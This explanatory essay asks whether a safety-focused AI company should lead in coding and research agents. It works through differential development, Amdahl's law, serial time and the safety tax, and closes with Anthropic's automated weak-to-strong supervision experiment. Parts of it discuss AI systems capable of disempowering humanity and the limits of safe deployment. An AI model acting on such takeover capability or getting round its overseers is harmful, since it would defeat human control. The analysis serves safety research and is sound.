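# Leading in AI coding and research skill as a way to speed up safety work

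## The argument and its premises

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and changes software on its own. A person gives it a task in ordinary language, such as a description of a bug. The agent reads the existing code, edits it, runs it, checks the errors and tries again until the program works. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe a routine upgrade at the company, which makes the Claude models, that had begun to crash tens of thousands of AI training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag behind the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Favaro and Clark estimate that the same work would have taken two to three days without Claude.

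A research agent does more of the scientist's job than a coding agent does: it proposes an experiment, codes it, runs it and interprets the result, with little human help. The two kinds of agent overlap because most experiments on AI models are themselves programs. Favaro and Clark divide the building of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) into engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, setting up the machines and overseeing the training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. On their account, by mid-2026 Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out an experiment that someone else had specified well, but was still much worse at choosing goals.

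Such agents can be used for alignment research, security work and capabilities research. Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Security work finds and fixes flaws in software, in cryptography and in the systems that hold AI models. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can remove the developer's safeguards. "Safety work" below means both alignment research and security work. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same more cheaply. Developing a more efficient training method counts as capabilities research even if nobody has a new use for the model in mind.

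A company has a domain lead when it has the best model in one category of skill, such as coding or autonomous research, even if it doesn't have the best model overall. The leading model can be one that only the company's own staff use. The dispute is over whether a company that puts safety first has a good safety reason to seek a lead in coding and research skill.

### Differential development

The usual defence of such a lead borrows an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which argued that a ban will probably not stop a technology with large commercial potential, but that people can influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. Bostrom proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others, so that vaccines and sensors, for example, are developed ahead of biological weapons.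 Here, differential development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that the protective ones arrive first.

Bostrom also considered advances that help offence and defence equally. He wrote that these are neutral for security unless a responsible country makes them, in which case they improve security to the extent that they widen its lead over potential enemies. He had states and weapons in mind, but a safety-focused company could use the same exception to argue that it matters who has the most coding skill, even if that skill helps everyone's research.

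### The defence in five premises

Defenders of this strategy argue that a safety-focused company should try to lead in AI coding and research skill because AI systems with these skills will do much of the alignment and security work the world needs, and because the skills will do more good if that company has them first. Their argument has five premises.

1. A shortage of skilled labour limits safety work. More experiments, audits and repairs are worth doing than there are people able to do them. The premise fails to the extent that something else sets the pace, such as computing power for experiments, or steps that take a fixed stretch of calendar time however many hands are available. What actually holds safety research back?

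2. Coding and research skill can supply that labour. Here there is a record to consult: what have agents already done for alignment research, and what have they done for security?

3. Safety gains enough from these skills relative to capabilities. "Enough" needs a definition, since a speed-up of both fields might leave safety better or worse off. After that the matter is empirical. Which field gains more from the same agents, and can a company advance the skills that safety needs without advancing the rest?

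4. Being first adds something that using another lab's model would not. A safety team can, after all, pay a competitor for access to its coding agent. So what does a lead give beyond access, and what does the race for it cost?

5. The leader spends the gain on safety. A company with excellent research agents can point them at anything. Where do its staff, its computing power and its agents in fact go?

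Premises 1 and 2 alone support the weaker conclusion that safety researchers should use coding and research agents. This conclusion doesn't settle who should build the agents or how soon. Someone could believe that safety teams should automate everything they can and still wish the agents had arrived ten years later. Premises 3, 4 and 5 add the reason for being the first to build them.

The five-premise argument is a reconstruction. People at three frontier AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have published parts of it, but none of the statements below contains the whole argument.

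### Who has argued for which part

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) comes closest to an official source for the idea. It says a key goal is to "differentially accelerate this safety work", and it lists the research programmes involved: better ways of supervising models, interpretability (reverse-engineering what goes on inside a neural network), training models to follow sound processes instead of pursuing outcomes, and studying how models learn and generalise. Coding skill is not on the list, and the document does not present it as a way to speed up safety work. It mentions code models elsewhere, as an early sign of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research and very powerful systems arrive especially quickly.

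The company did defend safety research on frontier models in general, for four reasons. The most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers need to see how methods and properties change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work with large models can produce convincing evidence of the danger. In a footnote that bears directly on premise 4, the company adds that paying for access to someone else's model is not enough, because interpretability, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and reinforcement learning (training by reward) require a model that the company develops itself.

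That supports only the weaker claim that a lab should have a frontier model, not that it should have the best one. Anthropic's own approach at the time was close to this. It generally did not publish its capabilities research, to avoid speeding up the field, and after training the first Claude in the spring of 2022 it chose to use the model for safety research before offering it to the public. Even the weaker claim holds only under narrow conditions. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic observations* that useful safety work must require cutting-edge models now, and that those models must already be advanced enough for the work to be useful.

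Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, came closer to the full argument in a 2024 essay on what the company would have to accomplish. The essay gave a personal view, and Bowman expected most colleagues to disagree with at least a few major points. Before AI can replace human researchers, Bowman wrote, staying close to the frontier is "perhaps our top priority", subject to safety constraints that could be very demanding, because a company that falls behind loses most of its chance to contribute. In the next period, AI systems roughly as able as people would do the safety researchers' "homework", including much of the work of learning to align systems smarter than themselves. If adequate safeguards exist by the time AI is broadly superhuman, Bowman expects the reason to be a surge of AI-accelerated safety research.

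This covers premises 1 and 2 and part of premise 4. It does not include premise 3, because Bowman expects AI-assisted research to speed up both capabilities and safety and does not say that safety benefits more. Bowman also does not single out coding.

The closest thing to a defence of leading in coding in particular is one sentence from Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer* (2026), Cherny recalls that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to build products at all. If it did, the product had to involve coding, because "that helps us build better coding models and it helps us study safety." Cherny does not explain how it helps safety, or whether it helps safety more than it helps build better models, which he mentions first. Sholto Douglas, also of Anthropic, gave a different reason in an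 interview that Global Advisors quotes. He said coding matters because it is where AI research itself will first accelerate. Douglas was talking about AI research as a whole, so critics could equally well use his remark as a premise.

A larger group of people argue only that AI should do safety research, and take no position on who ought to lead in coding. Jan Leike made this case while at OpenAI. His *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) listed automated alignment research as one of three parts of the company's approach, alongside training on human feedback and AI help for human evaluators. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), he divided a researcher's job into two parts: designing and running experiments, and deciding what to work on, from the broad direction down to the next script to run. He expected machine learning in general to get very good at running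 experiments, and said the way to accelerate alignment differentially would be to automate the choice of research.

If Leike was right, a lead in coding targets the wrong skill, because the whole industry will get better at running experiments whatever a safety-focused company does. The scarce contribution is judgement, which Favaro and Clark still found weak in Claude three years later. A defender can answer that judgement develops through practice at running experiments, or that very many cheap experiments can substitute for it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which reports an experiment where Claude agents studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, suggests the second answer.

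Google DeepMind also makes a case for automating safety work. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume that AI progress will not stop at human level. They conclude that for safety work to keep up, AI will eventually have to do "the vast majority of the cognitive labor relevant to AI safety". They expect AI tools to assist researchers at first and then take over harder and harder tasks. They call this transition a time of elevated risk because progress will be fast and people will have little time to make decisions. Their approach can be adapted to building an automated safety researcher, but they say this is not its main target. They do not argue that Google DeepMind should lead in AI coding for the sake of safety.

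Joe Carlsmith gave the most vivid argument for premises 1 and 2 in a 2025 talk at Anthropic, published as *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*. He argues that if huge numbers of very capable AIs can advance capabilities while only humans, who are slow and few, work on safety, then safety will fall behind unless someone holds capabilities back very hard or the problem happens to be easy. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* urges an early start on similar grounds, and counts monitoring and computer security as safety work along with alignment research. Both arguments concern what safety researchers should do when capable agents exist or soon will, so neither is a reason to develop such agents sooner.

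Anthropic's 2026 statements don't make this claim either. In *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the company asks whether models that already help to build their successors can help alignment researchers in the same way, and treats the answer as open. In Favaro and Clark's essay, Anthropic reports large gains in its own engineering, but says it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development so that alignment research and social institutions can keep up. The company would expect to use that option if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. There would be less need for the option if Anthropic's lead in coding were already putting safety ahead.

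William MacAskill uses differential development to argue the opposite. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* (2026), which he presents as work in progress, he applies the idea to the skills of AI systems and calls the ability to do AI research and development "the most worrying capability". He argues that once AI can fully automate that work, progress will probably become extremely fast. Most of the danger comes from this speed, in his view, because systems that people can control quickly give way to systems that they may not be able to control, and a small lead can become decisive. He would restrict the largest training runs that aim at this ability. He would encourage skills such as forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, finding agreements between rivals and rapid education, but his examples do not include coding. People who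 appeal to differential development can therefore disagree about whether AI research skill is protective or dangerous.

### The objection

The case against premise 3 begins with the overlap between safety and capabilities experiments on language models. To test whether a new training method makes a model more honest, a researcher gathers examples, writes the training code, starts the run on a cluster, debugs any crashes, scores the trained model on a test and decides what to change. Testing whether the method makes the model better at mathematics requires different examples and a different test, but nearly everything else is the same. An agent that can run the honesty experiment can therefore run the mathematics experiment too.

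Leike conceded much of this while arguing for automation. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* quotes a post of March 2022 in which he set out the goal of an "alignment MVP", a minimal AI system that can do alignment research about as well as human experts. He wrote that one of the main downsides is that a system very similar in design might speed up AI progress more than it speeds up alignment.

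The results of safety and capabilities research also overlap. AI Safety Book's *Safety and General Capabilities* warns of capabilities externalities, the unintended capability gains from safety work. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It makes models better behaved but also more valuable as products, and Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that safety researchers often argued over whether developing it was "really" safety research. Anthropic thought it was, because later alignment methods built on it. Critics can accept that history and still consider the commercial boost a drawback.

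So far this shows only that the two fields share these skills, which might help both equally. Critics give reasons why capabilities would gain more. A comment on Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* says that capabilities work can ultimately be checked against objective measures such as revenue, whereas alignment depends on human judgement, which may be wrong. Capabilities researchers can also try again after a failure, but this may not be possible after a failure to align a very powerful system. Anthropic agrees that alignment research, unlike capabilities research, often requires solving "fuzzier" problems. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* adds researcher Nate Soares's argument that some necessary parts of alignment research may be very hard to speed up in calendar time, even if agents make other necessary parts much faster. *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment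 plan* addresses premise 5, predicting that labs will have strong incentives to use their research assistants to make more powerful AI.

Defenders can reply, following Carlsmith, that other companies will automate capabilities research anyway, and that the only open question is whether safety researchers will have equally good tools. This reply has force, but it also weakens the case for leading. If rivals would soon have had the same skills anyway, a safety-focused company does little harm by getting there first, but it has only a short time in which being first could matter. A longer lead is worth more, but it also makes the company more responsible for the resulting speedup in capabilities research.

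## When speeding up both fields leaves safety better off

Critics argue that coding and research agents speed up capabilities research along with safety work. Even if they are right, whether safety ends up worse off depends on how much each field speeds up and how much work each has left.

### The ratio condition

Let A be the number of months that safety researchers need, at today's pace, to work out how to make a dangerously capable AI system safe. Let K be the number of months, again at today's pace, before some developer can build such a system. AI help then multiplies the speed of safety work by s and the speed of capabilities research by c. These are speed-up factors: s = 2 means that safety work advances twice as fast as it otherwise would. Safety is ready after A/s months and the dangerous system after K/c months, so safety finishes first, or at worst ties, only if A/s is no larger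 than K/c. Multiplying both sides by s/K gives the condition:

s/c ≥ A/K

Suppose, for illustration, that safety work needs A = 48 months and dangerous capability is K = 60 months away. A/K is then 0.8, so safety still finishes in time if its speed-up is at least 80% as large as that of capabilities research. Capabilities research can therefore gain somewhat more from the agents without safety coming too late. If safety instead needs 60 months and dangerous capability 48, the ratio rises to 1.25. Agents that double the speed of both fields would then bring safety in after 30 months and the dangerous system after 24, and no equal speed-up would reverse that order.

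Safety can finish first without benefiting from the agents. With A = 48 and K = 60, safety would have finished a year early with no extra help, and doubling both speeds cuts that lead to six months. So the condition gives someone who believes safety is ahead no reason to want the agents sooner. Someone who believes safety is behind should want them sooner only if they help safety more, by a large enough margin to meet the condition. A company weighing a particular advance in coding skill can compare percentages, since the advance raises s/c only if it raises s by a larger percentage than c. Because rivals may soon make the same advance, the company should count only the difference its own advance makes.

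The months of margin are also valuable in themselves. *"Slower tech development" can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* distinguishes the order in which technologies arrive from the time left before they arrive. Extra time lets existing efforts to reduce risk get further, including norms and governance, which most people wouldn't count as technologies. If a safety method exists six months before the dangerous system, other developers have six months to test and adopt it.

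Nobody has measured A or K, and people who agree about what agents can do may still disagree entirely about both. The condition also assumes that AI help multiplies what people already do. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* contrasts this with a model in which AI labour adds to human labour, and the choice between them matters a great deal for a small field. Suppose, again for illustration, that 100 people work on safety and 1,000 on capabilities, and that each field receives agents equivalent to another 1,000 people. If output is proportional to labour, safety work goes eleven times as fast and capabilities research only twice as fast. This supports premise 3, but it depends on both fields getting the same number of agents. If a company instead gives each existing researcher ten agents, both fields speed up elevenfold.

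### Amdahl's law

Agents rarely speed up a whole job. Amdahl's law gives the total gain from speeding up part of one. *AI's most important number has never been measured* traces the law to a four-page paper of 1967 about parallel processors. If agents take over a share p of the work and do that share m times as fast, then:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/m)

The first term in the denominator is the time taken by the work that agents don't do, and the second is the time taken by the work they do, both as fractions of the original total. As m grows without limit, the second term approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). Agents that did half of a job instantly would therefore only double its speed. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, gives an example with a smaller share: if literature review and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a research project, doing them 100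 times as fast shortens the project by less than 5%.

In the illustration with A = 48 and K = 60, if agents take over 60% of the work in each field and do it ten times as fast (m = 10), both fields speed up by a factor of 2.17. Safety finishes at 22.1 months and dangerous capability arrives at 27.6, so safety still finishes first, but its lead shrinks from 12 months to 5.5. If agents can take over only 40% of safety work but still 60% of capabilities work, s drops to 1.56 and s/c to 0.72, below the required 0.8. Safety then finishes at 30.7 months, about three months after dangerous capability arrives.

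| Share of safety work done by agents | Share of capabilities research done by agents | Safety ready (months) | Dangerous capability (months) | Safety's margin (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 48.0 | 60.0 | 12.0 |
| 60% | 60% | 22.1 | 27.6 | 5.5 |
| 47.2% | 60% | 27.6 | 27.6 | 0 |
| 40% | 60% | 30.7 | 27.6 | −3.1 |
| 75% | 60% | 15.6 | 27.6 | 12.0 |

Safety breaks even if agents do about 47% of its work. To keep its original 12-month margin, it would need agents to do 75%, well above the 60% they do in capabilities research. If agents do only 40% of safety work, making them faster isn't enough, because the remaining 60% would take 28.8 months even if they did their part instantly. This matters for a lab that hopes to help safety by leading in coding, because once coding no longer takes up much of a safety researcher's time, a better coding model raises m but not p.

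The gap between two values of p also matters more as automation nears completion, so the field that gets close to full automation first soon gets a much larger speed-up than the other. When m is 100 and agents do 30% of safety work and 39% of capabilities research, safety's speed-up is 87% as large as that of capabilities. If those shares are 90% and 99%, still nine points apart, it is only 18% as large.

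Amdahl's law is a severe version of a more general relationship. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones models a research team that divides a fixed budget between people and machines. If machines become λ times as productive at the tasks they already do, and those tasks take a share x of spending, the rate of progress initially rises by a factor of (1 − (1 − λ^(−b))x)^(−1/b). The parameter b runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a slow task holds back the rest. At b = 1 the expression becomes Amdahl's law. With b = 1/2 and machines taking a third of spending, Jones finds that infinitely productive machines would multiply the rate of progress by 2.25, whereas Amdahl's law would give a factor of 1.5.

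Softer bottlenecks can leave safety worse off. Setting b = 1/2 in the illustration where agents do 40% of safety work and 60% of capabilities research, with those figures read as shares of spending, speeds up both fields. But safety finishes at 25.3 months and dangerous capability arrives at 20.9, so safety is later relative to the danger than it was under Amdahl's law.

Jones expects the results to differ widely between fields. Very capable AI could multiply progress enormously in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics or software design, but the gain may be modest where physical experiments take up much of the work, as in drug development or particle physics. Capabilities research has bottlenecks too, and *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* uses the law to question *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI research speeds up dramatically. Every such bottleneck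 lowers c and so gives safety more time. Whether safety or capabilities has the larger automatable share is an empirical question, and *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* scores ten research areas to help answer it.

### Serial time

If part of a job stays slow because agents aren't yet good at it, a lab can put more people on it. Other work is hard to speed up even with more people, because each step has to wait for the one before. Serial time is the calendar time such work needs, however many people or machines are available.

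Nate Soares's *A note about differential technological development* focuses on serial time. He supposes that aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with roughly human breadth of ability) takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can work on at once, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four 25-year pieces that adding people can't shorten. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Research that completes all 900 parallel person-years but brings AGI two years closer is then fatal, because only 24 years remain for the 25-year pieces.

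Soares uses this model against researchers who say that their work advances capabilities but advances alignment more. Their defence counts how much alignment work gets done, but safety depends on how soon the last necessary piece is finished. In the model, their research completes nine-tenths of alignment work, measured in person-years, in return for two years of AGI progress. For the ratio condition, A is 25 years and K is 26, so A/K is 0.96. The research leaves s at 1, since the slowest pieces take as long as before, while c rises to 26/24, or 1.08. This makes s/c 0.92, which is below A/K, so safety fails.

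Soares thinks the real situation resembles the model, although it is less tidy. Observing how current systems behave is parallel work because many people can do it at once, while finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is serial. He argues that Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry each needed someone to retreat for years and rework the basic ideas. Sometimes a field has to raise a new generation on flawed concepts before anyone is both trained enough and young enough to replace those concepts. Soares expects only a handful of years between the first rudimentary AGI and disaster, too few for several rounds of this even if the world's best minds all join in. He makes an exception for some theoretical research that might also advance capabilities, because he considers its contribution to alignment much more serial than that of most work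 in the field.

One commenter on Soares's post asks whether building AGI also has serial stages. If it does, safety researchers who incidentally speed up only the parallel part of capabilities research aren't bringing AGI much closer. The commenter suspects Soares thinks little serial work remains in capabilities research, in which case they disagree about whether today's methods can reach AGI without new fundamental ideas.

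Another commenter points out that all of Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, and says engineering is far easier to divide up, citing rapid wartime progress. Someone replying in the same thread agrees about engineering but argues that alignment hasn't reached that stage, because nobody yet knows how to align an AGI even in principle. Once someone does, the replier says, a large number of engineers can help.

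A different objection is that some serial work on alignment can't start until models are good enough to study. One commenter observes that people can make little sense of the features inside small, shallow image networks, but can understand most of those inside deeper networks trained on richer images. Researchers may therefore need models with a certain level of capability before they can begin a long chain of interpretability work. This gives some support to Anthropic's argument for doing safety research on frontier models. Scalable oversight, which helps people supervise AI on tasks they can't easily judge, involves a similar tension. Another commenter notes that many of its methods improve capabilities when they work, which leaves less time for other alignment research.

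The most hopeful reply describes an "alignment escape velocity". Researchers might never find a complete theory of alignment, but they could have practical methods good enough for the current generation of models. They would use those models to develop methods for the next generation before anyone builds it, and repeat this with each generation. The methods have to stay ahead at every step, and the commenter thinks that in practice developers would have to coordinate to avoid building systems they don't know how to align.

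Soares's 25-year figure is for human researchers. AI systems might shorten the work by thinking faster, which is different from adding more researchers. Phil Trammell's *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) helps show where that might work. Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, argues that research speed depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means of dividing and recombining their work. A robot factory won't double its productivity within ten minutes, however many engineers join it, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

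AI research has limits of this kind too. Some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. Extra chips allow more runs at once, but shortening each run takes advances such as faster chips. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid duplicating one another's work, learn from one another's results and agree on who does what. Trammell expects AI agents to be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share everything they find. This could allow a large one-time increase in how many researchers a project can use, but further gains would depend on better ways to coordinate them.

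All of this lowers c as well as s, which partly answers Soares, because capabilities research can't turn unlimited agents into unlimited speed either. Trammell also points out that copies of one model share its biases, and that at present they think much more alike than a human team of the same size would. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. If alignment needs a new way of seeing the problem, as Soares believes, a very large team of near-identical agents is poorly suited to finding it. But Trammell thinks developers can eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

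Nobody yet knows how much of either field is serial. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording when extra agents stop helping. This experiment would be more informative about capabilities research than about alignment, because nobody can yet clearly define the parts of alignment that Soares has in mind.

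### The safety tax

The ratio condition has a single finish line, but AI developers will pass through many levels of capability, each with its own safety requirements. The safety tax on an AI system is whatever extra resources are needed to make it safe. *Safety tax functions* treats this tax as varying with how capable the technology is. The idea covers both a lasting solution to alignment, after which the tax would fall away, and a need for continual safety work, which would take a share of developers' resources indefinitely.

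In *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that better AI, unlike better solar panels, can help people do research and negotiate treaties, so one generation of systems changes the safety problem that the next will pose. The safety tax rises if developers automate capabilities research quickly compared with safety research, and falls if they automate safety research faster. AI may also help companies or countries reach agreements, which would make them better able to bear a high tax.

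Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, meaning somewhat better than people at most intellectual work. Systems about as able as people would struggle to build up independent power or to run a leading AI laboratory in secret, so making them safe enough to avoid catastrophe should take relatively little effort. The tax should fall once AI is vastly superhuman, because by then researchers will probably have a mature theory and long practice in aligning dangerous systems.

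This period is also when s and c could move furthest apart. Before it, people set the pace of learning to automate each field, so neither can get far ahead of the other. During it, AI might be superhuman at one field's hard tasks and mediocre at another's. Later, with very strong AI, developers can probably automate every kind of research well, and progress depends mostly on where they direct computing power. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that safety could be automated well before capabilities, but he gives reasons to expect the reverse, including that capabilities research has clearer measures of success. He isn't very confident in the overall picture. If it is roughly right, safety's average speed-up over a decade matters less than its speed-up just before and during the peak.

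Developers can also try to lower the tax. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated?* proposes using expensive, specially made safe agents only for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If those agents cost 20 times as much as ordinary ones, using them for everything would multiply the total bill by 20, while using them for exactly 1% of the work would raise it by 19%. A company could afford that 19% and still compete. The saving depends on recognising the risky tasks in advance, which may be hard in AI research because a routine-looking change to training code can affect how the next model behaves.

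### Two feedback loops and a sweet spot

*AI for AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes the same race as a contest between two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which help build the next ones. In the safety loop, people use AI systems they can already run safely to improve safety, which lets them safely run more capable systems that are more useful for safety work. Carlsmith pictures a developer's most capable system as an advancing frontier, which should stay within the limit set by the most capable system the developer could build and use safely.

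The safety loop can do this by outpacing the other loop or by restraining it. Outpacing it means raising s, mostly through automated alignment research. To restrain capabilities, people might use AI to forecast dangers, negotiate agreements between rivals or check that everyone is keeping to them, all of which could lower c. Carlsmith notes that restraint has a drawback for safety too, because safety researchers can't use more capable AI while developers are holding it back.

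He particularly emphasizes what he calls the "AI for AI safety sweet spot". In this range, AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically, if people can get that work out of them, but cannot disempower humanity, given the precautions in place. If developers can slow down for only a limited time, a pause in the sweet spot is worth more than an earlier one because very useful AI is available throughout it. A pause after the sweet spot means working alongside systems that could take over if they chose to.

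A lead in coding could bring a company to the sweet spot sooner, but wouldn't by itself make the sweet spot last longer. As Carlsmith says, AI systems in the sweet spot are probably also capable enough to drive rapid capabilities research, so the same agents could push the company past it. He also questions whether developers should save their restraint for later. Earlier pauses might make later ones easier by giving people practice and building the necessary institutions, and a developer that races ahead while promising to slow down at the last moment gives people reason to doubt that it will.

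The sweet spot may not exist. AI might become able to disempower humanity before it is much use for safety, or pass through the useful range too fast for anyone to benefit. People might also fail to get good safety work out of systems capable of it. A more practical worry is that AI will gain the skills to automate capabilities research well before the skills to automate safety research. In the earlier illustration, with agents doing 60% of the work in both fields, safety work finishes 5.5 months before dangerous capability arrives at 27.6 months. If the safety agents arrive a year later than the capabilities agents, safety work finishes at 28.6 months, which is too late. A delay of about ten months is enough to eliminate the lead. In a reply to readers of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith called it "very possible" that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate.

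His answer in that essay is partly to make A smaller. Researchers need only build Leike's "alignment MVP", the expert-level alignment researcher, and can then use it to work out how to align a superintelligence. Building it should be no harder than aligning a superintelligence, and Carlsmith thinks it is much easier. He still considers restraint extremely important, because doing large amounts of automated alignment research during an explosion in capabilities would be dangerous even if the research went well.

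Some people reject the safety loop because they believe AI labour will be unhelpful or unsafe until people have made radical progress on alignment by themselves. This amounts to setting s close to 1 for the part of the work that matters most. According to Carlsmith, the leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including Soares, went further in early 2024. They held that even today's human researchers aren't up to the task and that humanity should first enhance human intelligence. On that view, coding agents would mostly shorten the time available to do that.

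A critic commenting on Carlsmith's essay said that placing AI systems on a single scale of capability is an obvious oversimplification, though a reasonable one for a toy model. The critic had more serious doubts about the safe limit, because a company's ability to use a system safely depends on much besides the system's capability, including how well its staff coordinate. The critic added that every developer has its own frontier and its own limit, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith replied that he had acknowledged these complications, including the several dimensions of capability, and had chosen a simpler picture on purpose.

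The simplification matters a lot for a company that wants to lead in one kind of skill. On a single scale, better coding always moves a system closer to the point where it could disempower humanity. With several scales, a system might be excellent at running alignment experiments and still poor at deceiving people or acquiring resources, so developers could enlarge the sweet spot by choosing which skills to advance. Coding is a questionable choice for this, because a system that can find and repair flaws in software may also be able to exploit them. The critic's point about many developers also applies to the ratio condition, because K depends on whichever developer reaches dangerous capability first, and safety methods help only if that developer uses them.

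## What research agents have done for alignment research

How much AI can speed up safety work depends on how much of it agents can do. For alignment research, the most detailed evidence comes from two Anthropic experiments in 2026, in which teams of Claude agents worked for days with very little human help. The researchers in both experiments chose outcome-gradable tasks, whose results a computer can score against a fixed measure.

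### Teaching a strong model with a weak one

Wen, Qiu and colleagues begin *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026) with a version of premise 1, that they have far more promising research directions than researchers. They want to give well-specified problems to agents so that people can spend their time on vaguer and riskier ones.

They chose the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, a small-scale version of how people may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. A weak model, the teacher, stands in for the people. It labels a set of examples, some incorrectly, and a stronger model, the student, trains on those labels. If the student simply copies the teacher, it learns the mistakes too. But the student may be able to do better because of its earlier training, and the researcher's job is to bring that ability out without using the correct answers.

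In the main task, each example contained two chatbot replies, and the model had to say which was better. The teacher and student were open models from the Qwen family with about 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, small enough that each training run took under two hours. The researchers measured success by performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

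The ceiling is the score the same student reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that is right 75% of the time has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, which gives a PGR of 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher.

Nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, worked on the problem in parallel. Each had its own sandbox, an isolated environment where it could write code and train models. The agents posted their findings to a shared forum and uploaded code for the others to reuse. The researchers kept the correct labels out of the sandboxes, so an agent had to send its student's predictions to a separate server, which returned a PGR score. Agents could submit predictions as often as they liked.

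Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. Their work took 800 agent-hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The agents had some advantages in this comparison. They could invent methods, whereas the two researchers were tuning existing ones, and they started with the researchers' code for those methods. They also ran many more experiments, and *takes on automating alignment* suggests that people could have beaten Claude if they had run as many. That would mean Claude's ideas were no better than a person's, but the result could still be useful in a field short of labour, where few researchers have 800 hours to spend on one narrow problem.

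People also helped by giving each agent a different and deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on a few approaches. They still reached almost three times the human score, according to Anthropic, but that is well below 0.97. More detailed guidance made the results worse. Agents that had to follow a set sequence of planning, coding and testing did worse than agents with no prescribed workflow, which tended to test an idea using little compute before starting a full training run.

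### One of the agents' methods

One method, which reached a PGR of 0.78, treats the teacher as unreliable and estimates when to trust it. It works in five steps.

1. Before any training, ask the student which reply is better, using several wordings and both orders of the replies. Its average leaning gives a first estimate of the right answer.
2. For each example, record how confident the teacher is, how strongly the student leans, how much that leaning changes with the wording, and whether teacher and student agree.
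3. Use these features to estimate how often the teacher is wrong on different sorts of example. The correct answers are unknown, so the method looks for the error rates that make the teacher's actual labels most probable.
4. Combine the student's leaning with the teacher's label by Bayes' rule, which weighs each piece of evidence by its reliability. The result is a probability for each answer instead of a flat right or wrong.
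5. Train the student on these probabilities. Then use the improved student to estimate the teacher's error rates again, recompute the probabilities and repeat, for two rounds in all.

As an example of step 4, suppose the untrained student gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher picks B. If the teacher picks B 90% of the time when B is better and 10% of the time when A is better, the chance that A is better falls to about 21%, so the method mostly follows the teacher's choice. If those rates are 60% and 40%, the chance falls only to 61%, so the method still favors A, as the student did.

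This alternation between estimating hidden answers and refitting a model is an old statistical technique called expectation-maximisation. The agent adapted it to this problem and made it work. Wen and colleagues considered most of the agents' ideas simple and intuitive, and they spent far less time understanding and checking them than coming up with them would have taken. They had also expected several of the successful directions to fail.

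### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

The researchers took two methods that agents had found on the chat task and applied them to judging solutions to mathematics and programming problems. They could retune settings but not change the methods. The better method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which was still double the human baseline for programming. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on programming, because it relied on the untrained student's own judgements, which were much weaker for code.

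Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The Decoder reported in the headline of *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* that the results "vanished in production". The trial was narrow, though. Anthropic's summary calls the method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the expectation-maximisation method, which had scored 0.78 on the small models, below the top score of 0.97. They also tried only one way of asking the model for its preferences, and the answers were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect that a better way of asking would help.

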